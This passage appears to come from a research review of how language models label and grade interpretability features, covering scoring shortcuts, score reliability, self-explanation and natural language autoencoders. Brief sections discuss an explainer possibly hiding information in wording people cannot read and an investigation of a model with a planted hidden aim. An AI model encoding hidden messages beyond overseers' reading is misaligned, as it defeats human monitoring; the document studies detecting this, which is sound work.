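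Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA was prone to confirmation bias, and gave it a tool that has a new instance of GPT-4V describe images without access to the earlier hypotheses. This prevents the experiment so far from influencing the descriptions, but it doesn't remove any biases GPT-4V itself has in interpreting images.

Researchers still use such agents. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts over up to 25 rounds of experiments. Labels from these agents cost far more than one-shot labels. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), labeling 100 neurons using MAIA with GPT-4o cost about $65 for one image model and $116 for another.

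### Random features with good scores

A different kind of control starts with features that ought to be meaningless. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs while holding part of each one at its random starting values. In one version the feature directions stayed random. In another the encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature, stayed random. In a third the directions could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

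These controls had a reported interpretability score of 0.87 under Paulo and colleagues' scoring method, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores come from single runs, so the 0.03 gap is uncertain.

The third version, which matched the trained SAEs most closely, is only partly random because it leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with some meaningful direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this Gemma 2 2B layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

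Labels can be accurate even when the parts they describe are fully random. In a trained model, texts with similar content have similar activations, so a random direction may be most active on texts that have something in common. An untrained network could also have features with accurate labels. It gives every token its own random list of numbers, so a direction could easily be active on "bridge" and little else. "The word 'bridge'" would then be a correct label, and a grader that used it to predict the activations would deserve a high score.

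The result therefore isn't evidence that the explainer and grader made the same mistakes. It also doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because a grader that overrated every label by the same amount would leave the gap between trained and random features unchanged. Running Huang and colleagues' sentence test on both sets of labels would show whether the labels for random features are true. It would be wrong to infer from a high score that the SAE had found something the model learned or uses.

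Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. An explainer could describe such an SAE's features perfectly and still leave most of the known directions unlabeled.

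### Measuring false agreement with known wrong labels

The earlier formula for false agreement needs labels known to be wrong, and artificial functions can supply them. *FIND* has 50 modules with a built-in exception, and explainers often write labels that miss it. Researchers could give those labels to two graders from the same family and two from different families, then count how many wrong labels both graders in each pair accept. None of the studies above did this.

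Fifty labels would be too few to distinguish clearly between independent and correlated errors. In the earlier example, two graders jointly passed 4% of the wrong labels when their errors were independent and 12% when their errors had a correlation of 0.5. At 12%, the standard error would be 4.6 percentage points with 50 labels and about 1.5 points with 500. The graders would also need more test items from the exceptional regions than *FIND* now provides.

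A correlation measured this way might not hold for real features. Every function in *FIND* and every artificial neuron in the MAIA study has a short, accurate description because the researchers started from one. The vision neurons also cover only simple concepts that the detector can find. Models with planted misbehaviour are more realistic, since the known answer is a behaviour of a trained network. But nobody designed the GPT-2 neuron that responded to weekdays and websites after the word "on", and it isn't obvious what its correct label would be.

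## What the published scores measure

For real features, researchers mostly rely on the scores that existing pipelines produce. Two papers from 2026 re-examined those scores. One tested how well a simple program does on the test items without reading the label. The other measured how much a feature's score changes when the procedure is repeated with different texts, explainers or wording.

### Counting marks

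In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. A run normally has 20 texts on which the feature is active and five on which it is inactive. Every text has some marked tokens, and the grader judges whether they fit the label.

The program that builds these items marks the two kinds of text differently.

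1. In an active text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that text.
2. It works out how many active tokens the active texts have on average, including weak ones that it left unmarked, and rounds up. Call the result n.
3. In each inactive text, it marks n tokens.

Suppose a feature responds to three tokens in a text, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first reaches the threshold, so the text gets one mark. If the other active texts are similar, n is 3 and every inactive text gets three marks. Anyone could then tell active texts from inactive ones by counting the marks. In the stored runs, active texts have 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones have 3.6.

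The count rule classifies a text as active unless it has exactly n marks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the label. It classifies every inactive text correctly and misclassifies only the roughly 6% of active texts that also have exactly n marks.

The comparison is a little unfair because the rule uses n, which a grader doesn't have. Xupeng Chen also tried a version that labels a text "yes" if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run, and it scored 0.905. This version came from looking at the data, so Chen then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the graders scored 0.844. For Gemma 2 2B there were only 27 stored runs, too few to show whether this version beats the graders, although the rule that uses n clearly did (0.981 against 0.794).

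The position of the marks also reveals which texts are active. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 texts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the active ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. The program resets its random number generator before marking each inactive text, so the marks usually fall in the same places, and rarely in the middle. A rule that checks whether the middle token is marked scored 0.979. EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the texts by default, but it marks one fixed position in every inactive text, and a rule that checks that position scored 0.978.

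Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so these results depend on reconstructing them from the grading software. The reconstruction is probably right, since the same software reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs checked.

### Whether graders use the marks

A grader may never detect the pattern, and there is no evidence that the stored graders counted marks. A grader that counted them would tend to reject active texts with n marks, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, which graded almost all the runs, accepted those texts about as often as other active texts.

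The middle token may have influenced Gemini, which accepted active texts with an unmarked middle token 24 percentage points less often than other active texts in the same run. Such texts may be harder to judge, but for Llama the difference was only four points, which could be chance.

In a more direct test, Xupeng Chen removed the pattern by giving each inactive text the marks of an active text of the same length. If both kinds of text have the same distribution of marks, a rule based only on the marks gives a "yes" equally often for both, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Llama's average score changed by only 0.001, which suggests that it had already been using the labels. Google had retired Gemini 2.0 Flash by then. Its replacement in the test, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher without the pattern, but a quarter of its replies were in a format that the software couldn't read.

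Paulo and colleagues' earlier result with random labels is also reassuring. A grader that relied on marks would have scored well with any label, but the random labels scored only 0.51 on fuzzing. The items in that test may have had different patterns of marks, though.

Published rankings of features and SAEs could still be right if the scores are too high or too low. To test this, Xupeng Chen compared how 49 features ranked on Neuronpedia's texts and on newly cut ones. The rank correlation was 0.73, and a test with criteria fixed in advance did not find that the patterns had distorted the ranking. This is weak evidence that the rankings are safe, because nobody knows whether the test would detect a real distortion. In 200 trials that added an artificial cue to real data for about half the features, the test never reported harm, but the cue had barely changed the ranking.

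The new texts also show that labels contain real information. Each text was 64 tokens long, and the strongest activation could be anywhere in it. The grader was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when it read the correct label, and 0.013 when it read another feature's label. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

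### A baseline for every score

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes that every score should appear beside the best score achieved without the label. Choose a set of rules in advance that use only how the items were built, and let S be the highest score any of them gets. The grader's score counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > S

and

score with a shuffled label ≤ S

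A shuffled label is one that belongs to a different feature. By this standard, the stored fuzzing average of 0.838 is not evidence about the labels, because S is at least 0.969. This is true even for Llama, which apparently did read the labels, because the standard concerns what a score can prove on its own. The standard also depends on someone having thought of the right rules to try.

Scores on the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues can also be compared with the score of a grader that ignores the label. The texts in this benchmark are unmarked, so the grader has no marks to count. But the test has ten random texts and four active ones, and the score is accuracy. If the feature is inactive on all ten random texts, a grader that always answers "inactive" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. A score of 80% is only nine points higher.

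Simulation scores can also reward a grader that doesn't know which words matter. OpenAI's 2023 test mixed texts that strongly activate a neuron with random texts, so a grader can gain credit by telling the two groups apart. On 400 of those neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting each text's true average activation for every token in it scores 0.288. No grader could make that prediction, because it uses the real activations, but it shows how high a score can be without distinguishing between the words in a text.

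The correlation r can be split into a part from within texts and a part from between them:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between the texts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. The correlation between the texts' averages is r_b, and r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its tokens' activations. In Jev's score of 0.331 on the new texts, the first term was 0.285 and the second 0.045, so most of the score came from picking out the right tokens. Xupeng Chen recommends reporting r_w alongside the total.

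### Scores that change on repetition

Van der Ben and colleagues studied a different problem, which is whether a feature gets a similar score each time. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is also the measure in the earlier table on paraphrased labels:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The within-feature variance comes from repeating the test on the same feature under different conditions. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Each cell below gives the result for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

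| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |

Detection scores were fairly stable when GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash as explainer. Fuzzing scores were unstable under every change, including the paraphrasing described earlier. Some instability across corpora is legitimate, since a feature for legal language may have little to respond to in computer code. But scores also changed a lot between the Pile and C4, both collections of general text.

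The random draw greatly affected simulation scores. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw and less than 7% to the SAE's architecture. Their detailed breakdown gives 50% and 2%, so the draw again accounts for much more of the variance than the architecture. In that breakdown, the shares for corpus, draw, explainer, paraphrase and architecture add up to about 100%, so they leave out the differences between features and show only how the five sources compare with each other.

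It is doubtful that all of the variation between draws is noise. The average simulation scores over all features were as follows.

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Independent noise would mostly cancel out over more than 150 features, and it wouldn't produce the same pattern in two unrelated models. Something about how each draw was made probably moved most of the scores together. The same random seed may have chosen texts from the same places in every feature's list. If so, researchers who compare scores from different draws could mistake this shift for a difference between SAEs.

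Detection's low values in the first row also need careful interpretation because detection gave most features similar scores, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05 within each draw. The ICC is a ratio, so when features differ this little, even small changes in score can make it low.

Detection scores were stable across explainers, but on Pythia, the ten features that scored highest with one explainer didn't reliably overlap with the ten that scored highest with the other. Gemini Flash did all the grading, so the study didn't test how a different grader would affect the scores.

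In the main paraphrasing test, Gemini Flash both reworded the labels and graded them. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. When they used paraphrases from GPT-4o mini instead in a small follow-up, the ICC rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for detection and fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation. These changes are small, so a shared way of wording labels probably doesn't explain most of the stability on those two tests.

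They recommend that researchers repeat a test on several random draws before using it to compare SAEs. An ICC below 0.5 would be a warning about the scores. If the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance, that would be a warning about selecting features.

### Noise, shortcuts and shared error

The two papers study different faults, and neither directly measures the errors that similar models share. A score can have any combination of the two faults and these shared errors.

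| Fault | Example | What can reveal it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A label's score depends on which texts the test happens to include | Repeating the test on new draws | A single run |
| Shortcut in the items | Inactive texts have more marks than active ones | A rule that ignores the label, a shuffled label, or items without the pattern | Repeating the test, or adding a grader that uses the same shortcut |
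| Shared model error | The explainer and grader both use "gerund" for any word ending in "-ing" | A reader without the same habit, or labels known to be wrong | Repeating the test, a shuffled label, or another grader with the same habit |

A shortcut that raises every score by the same amount in every run adds no variance, so the ICC doesn't change. A shortcut that helps some features more than others can raise the ICC. Suppose the variance between features and the variance within them are both 0.02, which gives an ICC of 0.5. If a shortcut adds 0.02 to the variance between features and is the same in every run, the ICC becomes 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. The scores look more reliable because the mistake is consistent. A shared model error could have the same effect.

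Adding a second grader doesn't necessarily help. If two graders both applied the count rule to Neuronpedia's stored items, they would be right about 95% of the time regardless of the label, and they would make the same mistakes, giving an error correlation of 1. This would look like strong evidence of a shared bias, but the correlation might come only from the test.

Testing with shuffled labels would expose those graders, but not the mistake about gerunds. A grader that uses "gerund" as loosely as the explainer does would score well with the real label and no better than chance with a shuffled one, so the mistaken label would pass the proposed reporting standard.

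### Scoring features without labels

If the explainer and grader might share mistakes, one option is to remove the explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test whether a reader can tell from examples alone which texts activate a feature. In their main method, intruder detection, the reader sees four texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four activating texts in each trial have similar activation strengths, and the test covers the whole range of strengths across trials.

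Paulo and Belrose tried this intruder test on 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. Serving as the human participants themselves, they found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.84. The models mostly did worse than Paulo and Belrose, so there is little sign that the models were finding patterns people can't see.

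The models agreed with each other slightly more than with people. Claude's accuracies had a correlation of 0.88 with those of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.91 with those of QwQ 32B, an Alibaba model, while Llama and QwQ had correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 with the human results. Shared habits among the models could explain the gap, but the greater noise in the human results could be enough to account for it. With 15 questions per feature and an accuracy of 65%, the human results have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a model that answers 100 questions.

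Intruder detection uses no labels, so the explainer and grader can't misuse the same word. It also avoids penalising features that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. However, it doesn't check the labels that people will read, so a feature could get a perfect score while Neuronpedia displays a wrong label for it. The judge could also group texts the same way as the target model because the two models are similar.

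The test items may also contain a shortcut. Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder, matching the average number of marks in the active texts, rounded down. This removes most of the information in the number of marks but not in their arrangement. Active tokens are often adjacent, whereas random marks are usually scattered. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, a rule that looked for a single unbroken run of marks scored 0.924. A similar rule could be applied to the intruder items to measure how much the arrangement helps identify the intruder.

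Paulo and Belrose also tried a fast method that takes less compute because it uses a small embedding model instead of a large language model. The embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers representing its content, and the method measures whether active texts are more similar to each other than to inactive ones. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results. The embedding model mostly responds to the text as a whole and can't make much use of the marks. Using a very different kind of judge may reduce shared errors, but this one was also a much worse judge.

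### One concept per feature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, keep the label but change the question and the choice of features. They argue that an SAE's features should work as "atomic interpretable units", meaning that each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. They are particularly concerned about dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation but get the same weight as any other feature in an ordinary average.

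The DAME test samples features from every level of dominance. For each question, the grader gets a feature's label and three texts, one with low activation, one with medium and one with high. It ranks the texts by how strongly the feature should respond to them. Only the exact order counts as correct, so random guessing is right one time in six.

Every question therefore includes a real contrast in activation, even for a rare feature. The ranking also tests whether a label explains differences in activation strength, which yes-or-no tests don't measure. Zhang and Wang checked this with 80 artificial features, comparing a correct label with one that swapped the medium and high cases. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

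The drawback is that a label can be right about when a feature is active and still score poorly. If the feature is inactive on the text with the lowest activation, a grader with such a label can put that text last but has to guess the order of the other two, so it would get about half of the questions right.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. This small gap suggests that ordinary averages slightly overstate how well labels describe the features that matter most. To check the gap, they combined two explainers with two graders on six SAEs, and it persisted on average. The same design could be used to test for self-preference, but they did not use it for that.

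DAME still depends on a language model as judge. Zhang and Wang acknowledge this and expect that a better judge would change the results of all such tests in similar ways. To test features without a language model, they also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts and checked whether each feature was active only within a single concept. The dominant features again did worse.

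## Explainers and graders made from the target model itself

The remedies so far mostly make the explainer and grader less alike, or do without one of them. Some researchers have instead built explainers from the target model itself. They reason that a copy of the target can already process the format that the target learned for its own activations.

### Models trained to label their own features

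Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this on SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. They finetuned several models to write a feature's Neuronpedia label from its direction alone, without example texts. The direction takes the place of a word in the explainer's prompt. If the explainer and target use vectors with different numbers of dimensions, a learned matrix converts one into the other. The table gives scores out of 100 for 1,550 features kept out of training.

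| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia's label | Simulation score, features | Simulation score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, matrix trained in advance | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, matrix started at random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
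| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The target model and the models most closely related to it did best overall, even though Llama 3.1 70B is much stronger. The gap is widest for complete activations (last column), which none of the explainers had been trained on.

Much of the advantage seems to come from compatible activation formats. Training the matrix in advance to align the two models' activations raised the 70B model's last score from 12.6 to 33.8. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, did about as well as the target. So "self-knowledge" here may mean little more than being able to read the activations without converting them first.

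In the first column, GPT-4.1 mini judged how well each new label matched Neuronpedia's label, which a language model had also written. An explainer that repeated one of Neuronpedia's mistakes would get full marks for it. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 labels that had received the lowest score. They blamed the explainer for only about 28% of the failures, Neuronpedia's label for 43.5%, and the judge for 11%. The remaining features were active too rarely to describe well. In one example of a faulty Neuronpedia label, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but the label was about computational processes. The explainer's label was about comparisons and contrasts. The researchers examined only failures, so we don't know how many high-scoring labels repeat Neuronpedia's mistakes.

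These faults affect every explainer, so they probably don't account for the gap between Llama and Qwen. The simulation scores are better evidence because they use the target's real activations, although the simulator had learned from Neuronpedia's labels. On features, the self-trained explainer even beat Neuronpedia's labels, by 45.1 to 43.3.

The cleanest evidence comes from two tasks without labels. In the first, the explainer predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question will change if a hint is removed. Qwen3 8B, finetuned to predict its own behaviour, was exactly right 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, finetuned on the same task, was right 58.1% of the time. In the second, the explainer predicts what happens when activations from one sentence replace those in another. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Li, Guo and colleagues got the correct answers by running the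 target, so a mistake shared by an explainer and a grader can't have produced these gaps.

### Models explaining their own answers

Models also have a small advantage when they explain their answers in ordinary prose. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models tasks such as deciding from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The value of the explanation is the share of possible improvement that it delivers:

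gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether it mattered which model wrote an explanation by replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used only predictors from outside both families, so that no predictor could do better just because it read its own family's prose more easily. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

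That advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, and in every family the replacements kept at least 88% of the gain. Most of the useful content was available to an outsider with only the question and the answer. For between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations, all five predictors made a wrong prediction.

### Whose knowledge the explanation contains

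A verbalizer is a model that turns an activation into text. Suppose the target has just read "United States", and a verbalizer that receives the activation is asked for the country's currency and answers "dollar". The activation may have contained the currency, or it may have contained only the country's name and the verbalizer supplied the currency from its own knowledge. A verbalizer that is a copy of the target would give the same answer in either case.

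*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested verbalizers on six kinds of facts like this and compared them with the same model given only the original text and the question. Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time both with a verbalizer finetuned to answer questions about activations and with the text alone. Ministral 8B was right 61% of the time with the verbalizer and 68% with the text alone. A verbalization method that needs no training did much worse than the text-only comparison on both models.

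They also trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This method did about as well as the finetuned verbalizer on most of the six kinds of facts. Correct answers on such tests therefore don't show that the verbalizer extracted anything from the activation beyond the input text.

The two explanations can be distinguished when the verbalizer and the target know different things. In a controlled task, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used verbalizers that knew facts their targets did not, and the verbalizers often answered from their own knowledge. A verbalizer less similar to the target can therefore reveal a fault that would go unnoticed with a copy, but it may barely be able to read the target's activations. When Ministral read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of facts was between 0%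 and 20%, while Llama's was between 41% and 84%.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which copies of the target model both explain and grade. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in text, and another, the reconstructor, turns that text back into an activation.

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers take its activation h on one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale h to length 1.
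2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the same point, reads z and produces an estimate of h.

Plain copies of the target model don't work. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it produces nonsense. Anthropic therefore first prompts Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

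After this warm start, the two halves train together to minimise the reconstruction error:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(h)

Here V is the verbalizer, R is the reconstructor, and E is the average over many activations and sampled explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with lower error more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the wording it learned in the warm start.

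Anthropic reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The warm start usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An explanation lowers the reconstruction error if it helps the reconstructor recover the activation, whether or not the explanation is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction therefore shows only that an explanation identifies an activation. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for bread" for every text about greyhounds, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into the activation for greyhounds, the reconstruction error would still be very low.

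In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) tried something close to this on Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one NLA on normal summaries from Claude and another on summaries that Claude was told to make false. After joint training, the FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, even though 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible given the text. Training did remove some useless material. When every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps.

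The false summaries were still partly true, since Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a separate run, an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal summary, which covers that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the FVE reached with the false summaries.

### Anthropic's tests of its explanations

The verbalizer could also hide information in details that mean nothing to a person, such as the order of its sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by changing the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.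 In early runs without the warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

Confabulation was a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a chronicle called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage doesn't name. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of this NLA's claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. False claims were usually related to the topic. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic advises users to look for repeated themes and distrust single details.

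Deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This suggests more training should reduce confabulation, but the rate stayed roughly flat.

Claude models have several roles in the project, besides being the targets.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Writing the summaries for the warm start | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Splitting explanations into claims and judging them against the text | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
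| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic, and judging the rewrites | Claude |
| Investigating a model with a planted hidden aim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Grading the reports of that investigation | Claude Opus 4.6 |

The second job matters most here. Haiku 4.5 has the source text, so it can notice that a title is missing whether or not it shares the verbalizer's beliefs about Korean history. It also rejected most of the specific claims, so if it favours its own family's text, the true rate of confabulation is even higher than its grades suggest. But it could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the target was thinking, which nobody can look up.

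Anthropic also compared the explanations with SAE features active on the same tokens and found strong agreement. This check is partly independent, because an SAE learns its features without using words, so they can't reflect a verbalizer's habits of phrasing. But comparing a feature with a sentence requires a description of the feature, and a language model usually writes it. It also requires deciding whether a broad feature supports a specific claim, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in specificity makes agreement hard to measure. For example, a "Korean history" feature would seem to support the false mention of *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. It would help to know how often the same features seem to support an explanation of a different passage on the same topic.

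Some other checks depend much less on how a model reads a sentence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA explanations suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. Anthropic then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, the explanations suggested that Opus planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the target's activation. Opus then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

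The rhyme experiment shows that the explanation is connected to something that affects the output. In a similar experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed Opus's choice of numbers. Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from this result, taking it as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the edited activation may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, which would change the choice whatever the original activation contained.

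### Better reconstruction and more false claims

Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, so other researchers could check them with other judges. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, which comes from a different company than Claude and all the targets. The judge split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text.

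| Target of the released NLA | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

For the last column, DeepSeek received only the explanation and had to pick the real continuation of the text. It almost always chose correctly, even though it judged most claims in the same explanations unsupported. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about somebody's real name.

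A claim marked "unsupported" can still be true, because the judge checks only whether the source text states or implies it. A correct statement that the target was planning a rhyme, for example, would also count as unsupported. Names that the source text contradicts, however, are false.

Lek and colleagues then used Anthropic's method to train new NLAs for three models. As the FVE rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The explanations also became more informative, and a reader could increasingly tell from them whether Alice had lent Bob a book or Bob had lent one to Alice.

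This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that confabulation stays flat. Zhang and Turner also found that confabulation got worse, with the share of plausible claims falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after joint training. Their judge was Claude Opus 4.8, so DeepSeek's judgments alone don't explain the decline on open models. The Claude NLAs differ in size and training, and either difference could explain why their confabulation didn't get worse.

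Lek and colleagues think that part of the trouble is what the reconstruction error can reward. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach for an explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that receive that explanation. Suppose a target has four equally common activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no explanation at all.

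Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the explanation, and scores how well the reconstructor removes the noise. "Horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up and down when the noise makes them look possible. Flow-NLA was about as informative as the ordinary method, and 61% to 73% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 78% to 84% in their ordinary NLAs. The new reward still doesn't measure whether claims are true.

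### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstructor uses the individual claims at all. Scale the reconstruction score so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and call it s(z) for the explanation z. Now change one claim to a false alternative, such as 1519 to 1619, and leave everything else alone. The claim's grounding is the drop in the score:

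grounding = s(z) − s(z with the claim flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. On the released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, the explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. The score stayed high when the explanations were paraphrased but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. The reconstructor apparently relied on the gist of the explanation.

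The 2% is a lower bound, because the test misses much of what is in the activation. In a control with topics known to be in the activation, reconstruction recovered them only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7.5%, which is still low. But specific facts may behave differently from the topics used in the control. Repetition probably hides some grounding too. If an explanation mentions Korea four times, flipping one mention may change the reconstruction very little.

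Repetition would also help explain why Lek and colleagues found so much information in the explanations even though each single claim hardly matters to the reconstructor. Several inaccurate claims can together point to the right text.

Dingeto also used linear probes to look for the specific facts in the activations. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18%. Many of the specifics were probably not in the activation, so the verbalizer had to leave them out or invent them, and it often invented them.

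### Private codes and the independent reconstructor

It is hard to say exactly what a real activation contains, so Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes. A program generated these by filling slots in a template, so Dingeto knew whether each claim was true. Some slots came after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation couldn't contain what filled them.

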